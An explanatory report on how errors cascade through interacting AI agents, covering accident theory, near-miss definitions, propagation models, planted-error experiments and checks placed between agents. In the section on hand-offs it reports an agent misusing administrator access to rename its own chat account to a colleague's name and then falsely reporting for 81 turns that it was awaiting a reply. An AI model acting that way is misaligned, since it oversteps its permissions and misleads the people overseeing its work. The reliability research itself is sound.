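# Cascading Failures Among Interacting AI Systems, and Near Misses as Early Warnings

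## Systems of systems, cascades and near misses: the basic ideas

A cascading failure is a chain in which one fault causes further faults in other components, so a small disturbance can become a large one. Engineers know the pattern best from electric power grids. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* describes the standard case, in which the loss of a few components leads to a widespread blackout that disrupts transport, communications and water supply. Faults can now spread between AI systems too, because one system acts on another's output and many run on the same models, tools and cloud services.

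Large accidents of this kind are rare, so their risk is hard to estimate directly. Safety engineers in other industries have the same problem and often study near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, either because a check worked or by luck. How much can be learned about worse events from near misses is still disputed. Most of the terms in this debate come from the study of accidents in power stations, aircraft and weapons, and different fields use the same terms to mean different things.

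In an invented example, a chain of lamp shops buys forecasts from a software company, whose AI agent reads the shops' sales files and predicts how much stock they will need. The shops' purchasing agent turns each forecast into orders, and their bank's payment agent pays the suppliers. One week the forecasting agent mistakes a count of single lamps for a count of boxes of twelve and predicts demand for 6,000 lamps instead of 500. The purchasing agent orders 6,000 at $40 each, and the payment agent receives an instruction to send $240,000 instead of the usual $20,000. The bank holds the transfer because a fixed rule stops any payment above five times a customer's normal amount. A clerk calls the shops, someone checks the order and cancels it, and no money leaves the account.

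### Agents and the systems they form

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model, software that runs it in a loop (plan, act, observe the result, repeat), and software that connects it to tools. On this account, a system must run in a loop to count as an agent, which excludes a language model that answers one question and stops. The purchasing agent counts because it places an order, reads the supplier's reply and tries another supplier if stock is short.

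A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or act on the same environment. A shared file is enough to link them, since an agent that edits a spreadsheet affects every agent that later reads it. Interaction can also make the whole system behave in ways that nobody could deduce from its components individually, which Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call emergent behaviour. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found few that deliberately connected agents to each other, except in programming, where a lead agent hands pieces of work to others. Agents working for different people in a company could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code, so a company can be running a multi-agent system without having decided to build one.

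The lamp shops' arrangement is also a system of systems, a term that Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, tried to rescue from vagueness. Taken literally it covers a personal computer, whose disk drive and monitor are systems too. Size, complexity and geographic spread do not help much either, in his view, because they do not pick out systems that need a different kind of design. Maier proposed two criteria instead:

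- Operational independence: if someone took the whole apart, each component could still do useful work on its own.
- Managerial independence: the components do in fact run on their own. Their owners acquire them separately and manage them, at least in part, for their own purposes.

A single missile fails the test because its motor and sensor don't operate independently of it. An air-defence network passes if its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate independently. It would fail if one owner ran everything and had removed whatever allowed the parts to work alone. The three agents also form a system of systems, because the software company forecasts for many other retailers and the bank pays bills for thousands of customers. If the lamp shops had built all three agents solely to serve each other, the agents would form only a multi-agent system.

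Because the systems are independent in this way, no single owner sees the whole. The software company has the forecasts but not the orders, and the bank has an amount and a payee but no record of the reason for ordering 6,000 lamps. In Maier's main example, the Internet, each routing node keeps its own estimate of the state of the network, and these estimates may be incomplete or inconsistent with each other. No central body can impose a standard. This arrangement makes the Internet easy to extend and should, in principle, let it adapt locally around trouble, but Maier noted that its distributed protocols had turned out to be very prone to collective failures and needed careful tuning to avoid collapse. He also described a characteristic mistake, in which developers overestimate their control over how the whole system evolves and so fail to provide for cooperation where nobody can compel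 it. Reid and colleagues similarly conclude that when agents work across company boundaries, some failures arise from the interaction itself, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

### Cascades and common causes

In the lamp example, the forecasting agent's misreading caused the purchasing agent's bad order, which caused the bad payment instruction. This sequence, in which each error causes the next, is a cascade. The shops could have told their purchasing agent to check every forecast against the original sales file. But if both agents ran on the same language model, and that model tended to misread the file's layout, the purchasing agent could make the same mistake and the check would pass. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because both errors come from a shared weakness and the first does not cause the second.

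The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A delay or a limit between two agents can stop a cascade, but it doesn't help when two agents go wrong separately for the same reason. In that case, the shops need a checker that does not share the weakness, such as a different model or a person. Reid and colleagues list both patterns among the reasons agents are harder to govern than human staff. A failure can spread through a system of agents faster than people can step in, and when a company starts many agents from one specification, a single flaw appears in all of them at once.

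Real events often combine cascades and common causes. During the winter storm that struck Texas in February 2021, failures in natural gas production cascaded to gas-fired power stations, then to the wider grid, the water system and the petrochemical industry. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* uses the storm as its example of a catastrophe for which no single operator was responsible. The cold was also a common cause of failure, because it froze equipment at power stations directly.

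In a cascade, as Dobson describes it, each failure weakens the system and makes the next more likely. In a power grid, for example, lines that trip push their load onto the lines that remain. The lamp chain differs in this respect, because a bad forecast misinforms the purchasing agent without weakening it. But many errors at once can weaken the chain. If the same misreading hit 900 of the software company's customers on one morning, the bank's clerks would face 900 held payments and would give each call less attention than they gave the one that saved the lamp shops.

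### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the American sociologist Charles Perrow began to ask why some technologies seem to produce accidents however hard people work to prevent them. His answer, published in *Normal Accidents* in 1984, rests on two properties of a system.

Perrow's first property is interactive complexity, the potential for components to interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. He contrasts it with linear systems, where components are physically separated, each control has one purpose, feedback loops are few, and operators have direct information and understand the process well. His second property is tight coupling, which means that a process has little slack. Operators cannot delay or reorder its steps, whereas a loosely coupled process can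 wait while people improvise. A tightly coupled process also has only one way to reach the goal and no buffers except those designers deliberately built in.

Either property is manageable alone, but the combination is dangerous because complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening and tight coupling leaves them no time to find out. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from how the systems are built, even though they may be rare. He concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

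The lamp chain is tightly coupled, since an order can follow a forecast within seconds. It is hardly complex, because the error moves in one direction and anyone with access to all three logs could trace it in an afternoon. It would become complex if the oversized order pushed up the supplier's prices, and another retailer's forecasting agent treated the rise as a sign of demand and raised its own forecast. The resulting loop would run through several companies without any of them having designed it.

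Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others replied that some organisations run hazardous technology for long periods with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and attributed the good record to four features. Leaders put safety alongside performance, and people throughout the organisation agree on both. A shared culture of reliability lets people far down the hierarchy make decisions. The organisation constantly learns from accidents and near misses. It also has plenty of redundancy, in the form of backup equipment and people. Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as a high-reliability organisation if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

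Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both camps. They point out that Roberts's rule excludes almost no organisation, since one can imagine a failure at every second of most hazardous work. Their main objection is that the organisations in the high-reliability studies lack the properties that worried Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors with carefully limited handovers and keeping enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. The high-reliability researchers also describe organisations whose members know nearly everything technical about what they do. NASA had no such knowledge of the Space Shuttle, which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for potential problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

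AI agents look more like the Shuttle. Reid and colleagues list ways that language models are unreliable, including inventing answers and being sensitive to small changes in the wording of an instruction. They say that these problems remain hard to characterise scientifically. An organisation that runs such agents therefore cannot meet the condition of near-complete technical knowledge, whatever its culture.

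Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, or loosen its coupling, and they can put lifeboats on a ship without predicting every way it might sink. (Leveson's own theory, which treats safety as a matter of control, goes further.) Their position seems stronger than Perrow's, and it applies directly to the lamp shops. An overnight pause between order and payment would give people time to check the orders, but the shops would lose some of the speed they adopted agents for.

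Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, tested the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) on the United States' nuclear weapons. The case looked favourable to the high-reliability side, since the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had been no accidental nuclear explosion or accidental war. Sagan looked for the close calls behind that record. One happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air force centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases too. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway with his lights flashing.

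Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Safety devices had sometimes created new dangers, and secrecy and the interests of the armed services had got in the way of learning. A defender of the other theory can answer that something stopped the chain of failures every time, and the close calls alone are not enough to tell whether it was good organisation or luck. Sagan's method matters here as much as his conclusion, because a record without accidents was compatible with both theories and he had to use near misses to tell them apart.

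### Layers of barriers

An improvised barrier kept the bear from causing the fighters to take off. A barrier is anything that stops a fault from becoming harm, such as a check, a limit, an isolated environment or a human decision. James Reason, a British psychologist, gave the best-known picture of how barriers work together, comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Every slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes briefly line up and let a hazard pass through all the slices. Some holes come from what Reason called active failures, the slips of the people at the controls. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which may go unnoticed for years.

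The lamp chain had three slices. The software company had a check on implausible forecasts, but an engineer had switched it off during a sales promotion and forgotten to turn it back on. The purchasing agent had a spending cap, but its designers had set it per lamp rather than per order. Both flaws were latent conditions. The third slice was the bank's rule, which worked.

Extra barriers help less than a simple calculation suggests. If each of three barriers misses one error in ten, and their misses are independent, then all three miss one error in a thousand. If they tend to miss the same errors, the true figure can be much closer to one in ten. Perrow also objected that a barrier is itself a component and can fail in new ways. Dulac and colleagues recount that at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety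 feature broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

### Near misses, precursors, hazards and incidents

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The sales file that an agent can read in two ways is a hazard, and was one long before the bad week. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because a barrier held or by luck. A precursor is an event that forms part of a known path to a serious accident. Near misses and precursors can overlap, but an event can be one without being the other. If the forecasting agent had misread a test file in February and no order had followed, few people would call that a near miss, but it would be a precursor for anyone who had already traced the path from misreading to payment. A near miss can also come by a route that nobody had mapped. Neither definition depends on the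 assumption, made in Herbert Heinrich's accident triangle of the 1930s, that frequent small events share their causes with rare large ones.

"Incident" is the most troublesome of the four words because aviation and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) use it in almost opposite ways. In aviation, an incident is less serious than an accident. The AI Incident Database's page *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out but an accident if it burns someone on the flight deck. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, such as injury, violations of rights, disruption of critical infrastructure or damage to property. An event that could plausibly lead to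 such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that explicitly includes near misses. Both OECD definitions also explicitly cover interactions between two or more AI systems.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports maintained by volunteers and researchers, has always accepted reports of near harm as well as harm. By 2022 its editors had a backlog of reports in which no harmful event had yet occurred. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second category, the "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or has not yet been detected. The idea came from computer security, which records known software weaknesses separately from actual data exposures.

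The AI Incident Database's current rules narrow the definition of near harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask editors to look for a factor independent of the system that prevented the harm. It is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes no such exception in its working definition, which covers any event that could have resulted in harm but did not. It notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

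Suppose the mistaken order had been for $90,000, too little to trigger the bank's rule, and a clerk had noticed the odd figure by chance. How we classify the possible outcomes depends on which of the three definitions we use.

| Definition | The money is lost | The bank's fixed rule holds the payment | A clerk notices by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perset and Aranda (OECD) | AI incident | AI hazard | AI hazard |
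| Atherton and McGregor (AI Incident Database) | AI incident | Usually not an incident, if the rule is part of the system | AI incident, as near harm |
| *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* | Incident (harm event) | Incident (near miss) | Incident (near miss) |

The database's exception is sensible, since banks hold odd payments every day and recording them all would overwhelm a public archive. But it tends to leave out the events that show which barriers are preventing harm. The exception is also hard to apply to a system of systems. From the software company's side, the bank's rule is an outside factor, so the event counts as near harm. If the three agents count as one system, the rule is a built-in safeguard that worked as designed, and the database excludes the event.

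Readers often cannot tell from the available reports even whether harm occurred. In an early classification of 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

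## How an error passes from one AI agent to the next

Some incident reports don't make clear whether any harm occurred, and they are even less useful for tracing an error from one agent to another. Researchers can trace an error in an experiment because they keep every message and can repeat a task with a single false sentence added. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, one planted error reaches every agent within three rounds of messages, while in others errors become less frequent as the work proceeds.

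### A single hand-off

In the lamp shops' chain, the hand-off begins when the forecasting agent writes "6,000 lamps" in a message. So far the error is only text. The purchasing agent's software then adds the message to its model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output. The context also includes the agent's instructions and any files it has opened.

The purchasing agent may accept the figure and order 6,000 lamps. It may instead correct the figure, perhaps because a file of past orders in the same context shows about 500. It may also make the error worse, perhaps by adding a 10% safety margin or by attributing the surge to a holiday, which gives the next reader a false reason to believe the number. An agent can also spoil correct work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of large language model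 (LLM) agents estimating probabilities, in which criticism from the others suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, later agents in a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier agents had any substance.

To count how often errors spread, researchers need a rule for when an agent has adopted one. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count a false claim as adopted if the agent's output states it or would not be justified without it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. By this rule, the purchasing agent has adopted the forecast once it orders 6,000 lamps, even if the order never mentions demand.

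The agent then saves its result in a shared record or acts on it. If it saves "lamp demand has risen twelvefold" in a file that others use, they see it presented as a fact, with no sign that it came from one agent's reading of a confusing column. An action such as a payment changes something outside the agents, and correcting the file afterwards doesn't recover the money.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that left errors in both the agent's memory and the company chat system. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the chat as an administrator and, instead of looking for Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting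 the agent's memory would have removed its false belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would have kept its new name.

### A simple model of a chain

Suppose that a piece of work passes through a line of agents, and let e(k) be the chance that it is in error after k hand-offs. At each hand-off, the receiving agent corrects an existing error with probability c and introduces an error into correct work with probability s. Then

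e(k+1) = e(k)(1 − c) + (1 − e(k))s

The first term on the right is the chance that an existing error survives the hand-off, and the second is the chance that a new one is introduced. If s = 0.02, the work starts out correct and no agent ever corrects anything, the chance of error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, after ten hand-offs and about 64% after fifty. If each agent instead corrects 30% of the errors it receives, the chance is only about 6% after ten hand-offs and hardly rises after that, because e(k) approaches s/(s + c), which is 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%.

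This steady level explains some of the conflict between experiments. Even with identical agents, the chance of error rises along a chain that starts below the steady level and falls along one that starts above it. An experimenter who plants an error at the start sets e(0) = 1. With c = 0.3, the chance of error then falls to about 36% after three hand-offs and 8% after ten, so the experimenter would report that errors fade. Another experimenter who gave the same agents correct work would see the chance of error rise from zero to 6% and report that errors accumulate.

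The model has several limitations. It treats work as either right or wrong, so a mistaken order for 600 lamps counts the same as a mistaken order for 6,000. It keeps the correction rate constant, although a false figure may look more credible once three agents have repeated it, and later agents may no longer see the file that would expose it. It also treats each agent's chance of noticing an error as independent of the others', which is wrong if the agents share blind spots. It omits actions that no later agent can undo. And it describes agents working in a line, whereas many agents receive input from several others at once.

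### From a chain to a network

Xie and colleagues model the agents as a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first one's output enters the second one's context. In each round, every neighbour that holds a false claim has a chance β of passing it on, and an agent that holds the claim drops it with chance δ. If m neighbours hold the claim, the chance that at least one of them passes it on is 1 − (1 − β)^m. For a team in which all the agents read each other, the best-fitting value of β was 0.37. At that value, a single neighbour passes the claim on 37% of the time, and at least one of three neighbours does so 75% of the time, so a claim that is not very convincing can still spread through repetition.

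From this they derive an early test of whether a small error will grow:

βρ(A) > δ

Here A is the table of which agents read which others, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, roughly the factor by which the connections multiply a small disturbance in each round. (It is related to the propagation rate λ, discussed later with the size of cascades.) If every agent reads exactly three others, ρ(A) is 3. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the left side is 0.3 and the error grows. If the same agents each read only one other, the left side is 0.1 and the error dies out.

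The test has limited practical use. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the test never gives a warning, even though a single error can reach every agent further down the line. If the graph contains any loop, ρ(A) is at least 1. The fitted values of δ ranged from 0 to 0.025, far below every fitted value of β, so with those values every team with a loop fails the test. Xie and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

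Researchers tested six software frameworks for building teams of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange the agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI put one agent at the centre, and in AutoGen and CAMEL the agents broadcast to each other. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted it, including in teams with a reviewer or quality-control role. The error passed from one agent to the next along the chains, but reached all the workers at once when a central agent adopted it.

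How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In both centralised frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team. When one started with a worker, the average spread was only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because the error had to get past the central agent first.

When the researchers stepped in to correct the error at round two, the team had already produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work on average. By round six, it had produced 3.9. These figures measure how much work someone would have to redo. More contaminated work will have built up by a later round even if the agents accept the correction straight away, so the researchers' reading of the increase as growing resistance to correction seems too strong.

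The near-total spread also depends on the false notice being in the agents' standing instructions, which they are supposed to trust. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a plainly worded false claim into ordinary messages. It rarely reached the final result, except with MetaGPT on multi-step logic and calculation problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When they worded the claim to sound credible and fit the agents' roles, it reached the final result in 85% to 100% of runs in most settings, though in about half or fewer with CrewAI. β therefore depends on the message as well as on the agents.

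### Errors that nobody planted

In real use, most errors arise without anyone planting them. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. They had a language model read each run in full and fill in a structured record of what went wrong. Errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length.

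In 72% of the failed runs, a message or observation contained information that contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

These figures cannot be used to estimate c because the sample contains only failed runs. Runs in which an agent caught the error in time would mostly have succeeded, so they would not be in the sample. In about 63% of the failed runs (88% of 72%), the agents had the evidence they needed to correct the error but did not use it, so it is not clear that more information would have helped.

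Some errors came from the software around the agents. In 26 of a wider set of 58 hand-built runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone reading only the final answers would have blamed an agent for these errors.

It is often hard to say where an error began. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier than the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. The decisive step is the one whose correction would have prevented the failure, so it can differ from the origin. But *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports substantial disagreement among human experts about which step caused a failure. Any statistic about how far errors travel is therefore uncertain too.

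The most widely used classification of such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed it with six expert annotators from runs of seven popular frameworks, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. The full collection has 1,642 runs. MAST lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- System design: for example, an agent disobeys the task specification, repeats a step or loses the conversation history.
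- Misalignment between agents: an agent ignores what another has told it, or goes ahead with an ambiguous request instead of asking.
- Task verification: an agent stops too early, or checks a wrong result and approves it.

MAST sorts failures by type but does not show how one leads to another. It is still useful for deciding where to put checks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches MAST's three groups of failures to the instructions each agent receives, the hand-offs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the finished work.

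Cemri and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and predicted that better models alone would not remove these failures. Later evidence on verification partly supports this prediction. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models carrying out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it occurred in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. Incorrect verification was therefore common in failed runs but did not always make a run fail.

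MAST is based on runs in which the agents shared a coordinator and a workspace, whereas the lamp shops' three agents belong to three companies and keep their own records. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise in such a setting, while other failures arise only there. The same act can serve one owner faithfully and be a failure for another. Nearly all the experiments on how errors spread use teams with a shared coordinator and workspace, so applying their numbers to systems of systems requires caution.

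### Why errors fade in some experiments

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors shrank as answers passed along a chain of AI agents. A hallucination is fluent output with false or unsupported claims. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers split every answer into single claims and used both reference facts and a language model's judgement to produce a score from 0 (well supported) to 1. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

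They also matched claims from one answer to the next. At the average hand-off, the next agent corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened 19.4% and left 21.3% unchanged. It made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. Another 3.8% had been correct until the next agent distorted or removed them. Part of the improvement came from deleting claims, which helps to explain why factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

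Another weakness of the main comparison is that the models appear to have always worked in the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B last. LLaMA's average score of 0.272413 is identical to the average for the third position, and the other figures fit the same pattern. The fall in scores could therefore reflect the change of model as much as the effect of passing work along.

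A separate test of all six model orders helps distinguish the effect of seeing earlier answers from the effect of which model goes last. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, and chains that ended with it scored 0.326 and 0.338, where lower is better. The same model did better when it could see earlier answers, so some of the reduction seems real. But chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, so the choice of the last model mattered too.

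In a chain where each agent reads only the previous agent's output, the correction rate c is roughly 1 − β. Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.92 for chains, which gives a correction rate of about 0.08 at each attempt, compared with about 0.35 here. The difference is probably due mainly to the tasks. A language model has already learned a lot about photosynthesis, so it can notice a false statement about it. It has no independent knowledge of where a company has moved its data, and the lamp shops' purchasing agent has no knowledge of next month's demand unless someone gives it the sales files.

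In *Hallucination Cascade*, each agent rewrote the same answer, so every hand-off was a chance to edit it. In many working systems, the next agent instead builds on what it receives. For example, a programmer agent that gets a wrong specification writes code to fit it, and a tester agent may then check the code against the same specification.

The two studies' different starting points and measures also made opposite results more likely. Jamshidi and colleagues began with answers that already had many unsupported claims and averaged over all of them, which left plenty of room for improvement. Xie and colleagues began with one affected agent and counted how many others adopted a single claim, so the count had little room to fall. Both results can be right, and neither is enough on its own to predict whether a new system will amplify its errors.

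### Comparing ways to organise agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared five ways of organising agents. It tested 260 combinations of structure, model and task set, giving each structure the same prompts, tools and computing budget. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six task sets covered web research, finance, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and system administration.

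| Structure | Tasks solved | Extra turns of reasoning | "Trace-level" error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents whose outputs are joined together | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| A coordinator that directs and checks the others | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| A coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

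The independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, which is 1.18 times the single agent's rate of 53.4%, and the other three structures failed about as often as the single agent. The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of these failure rates, because even a structure that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often as the single agent.

According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), if n agents each make an error with probability p, and any one error spoils the combined result, the chance of failure is at most np. Four agents can therefore multiply a single agent's risk by no more than four.

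The factor in the table instead measures the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text the agents generated. This makes the ranking strange, because they found no coordination failures among the independent agents. Those agents do not communicate, so the ranking can hardly show errors cascading from one agent to another. The factor also did not help to predict success once the researchers controlled for other features of the structures (p = 0.658).

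Their counts of particular errors are easier to interpret. Agents left out needed information at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline and 8.3% with a coordinator. Contradictions fell from between 12.3% and 18.7% to 9.1%. But misread messages and conflicts over who should do what rose from 1.8% with a coordinator to 12.4% when the agents could also message each other directly.

The best structure depended heavily on the task. On the finance tasks, a team with a coordinator solved 63.1% and a single agent solved 34.9%, because the team's agents could research regulation, company filings and operations separately. On the Minecraft planning tasks, a single agent solved 56.8%, and every kind of team did worse, solving between 17.0% and 34.6%. The coordinator there tended to split a short sequence of steps among agents that weren't needed.

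In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how team structure affects the harm done by false information. They used three Qwen models in six kinds of team and ran each question once normally and once with false information added. The questions required agents to combine facts from several documents. When every agent that read the shared task received the false information, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Most of the damage therefore came from a source the agents shared rather than from one agent misleading the rest.

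The team's structure still affected the results when the whole team was exposed. With the same 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 0.34 to 0.28 in a team with rounds of feedback, and from 0.38 to 0.08 in a team where all the agents were connected.

Yu and colleagues also asked whether measurements of single agents could predict how a whole team would respond. Their method, called REPA, fits two tables of numbers for each agent. Table A describes how a change in earlier messages alters the agent's input, and table M describes how a change in the input alters its output:

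input change = A × (changes arriving from outside and from earlier agents)

output change = M × (input change)

REPA then combines the tables in the order the agents work. With single numbers in place of tables, if one agent passes on 80% of a change and the next passes on 50% of what it receives, 40% reaches the end. If another route carries 20%, the total is 60%.

REPA's predictions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses, compared with 0.47 for a method that went directly from the planted error to the final output. The correlation reflects how well a method ranks arrangements by the strength of their response. The typical error in the predicted size of the response barely improved, from about 0.25 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas built for this purpose, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. REPA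 also requires about 100 measurements for each agent. It predicts how much the content will change, so it can help identify weak spots in a team but doesn't estimate how likely the team is to fail.

### Checks that stop an error

Ordinary monitoring often misses these errors. *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. A useful check therefore has to examine the content of the messages as well as whether the software has crashed.

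Xie and colleagues built such a check and placed it between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence. It either labels any other claim as unverified and passes it on, or has a language model check it against retrieved evidence. In the strictest setting, the language model checks every uncertain claim, while in the balanced setting it checks only those from influential agents.

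The fastest setting kept the planted error out of the final result in 89% of runs, the balanced one in 93% and the strictest in 94%. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, the figure was 32%. These are averages, and the fastest setting did worse with LangGraph, where it succeeded in only 58.3% of runs against one style of credible wording. For each usable result, the strictest setting processed about 57,600 tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write), compared with 12,700 for self-review.

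Two rival methods avoided the error in 79% and 76% of runs, often by stopping the work. They produced a usable and correct-enough result, free of the planted claim, in only 11% and 16% of runs. Xie and colleagues' own check had an advantage because it could use a knowledge base they had built for the experiment. The lamp shops would need a similarly reliable record of their sales before a check like this could catch the bad forecast.

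The most useful result came from a version of the check that could detect errors but could not block messages or send them back. It kept the error out in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no protection, and used more computation than any other version. This fits the failed runs in which an agent or tool flagged a problem but the error remained. In the lamp example, the bank's rule worked because it held the payment; if it had only logged a warning, the $240,000 would have been sent.

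The agent whose output changes most may only be passing on another agent's mistake, so it is not always the right place to intervene. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent at a time and tried to identify it from the effects. Choosing the agent with the largest change was correct 43% of the time, while REPA, a method that allows for changes inherited from earlier agents, was correct 77% of the time. In a related test, they damaged agents' instructions and let each method repair only one agent. Repairing the agent REPA chose raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the 0.32 of an undamaged team.

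Restarting the agent from a saved copy is a cruder remedy. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy, which the restored agent would have carried out again.

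## Why redundant AI components fail together

A second agent can catch a bad plan that the first agent would repeat if restarted. But if both agents share the weakness that caused the flaw, the second may miss it. Such common-cause failures limit how much protection extra checkers provide.

### The arithmetic of three reviewers

Suppose the lamp shops install three AI reviewers, any of which can stop a bad forecast, and each one misses 10% of bad forecasts. If their misses were independent, only 0.1% of bad forecasts would get past all three. Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a column heading that all three misread. All three would then miss the 2% of bad forecasts affected by this cause. In total, about 2% of bad forecasts would get past all three, roughly twenty times as many as with independent misses.

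Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Here β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other components. (It is unrelated to the β in the previous section, which measured how readily an error passes between agents.) If each of n components fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail together is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If each reviewer has a 10% miss rate (p = 0.1) and a fifth of those misses come from a shared cause (β = 0.2), a second reviewer cuts the joint miss rate from 10% to 2.6%, and a third cuts it to 2.05%. Seven more would only bring it to 2.00%, because extra reviewers don't reduce the misses that come from the shared cause. The model is crude because it assumes a shared cause makes every reviewer fail, while a real one might affect only two of the three.

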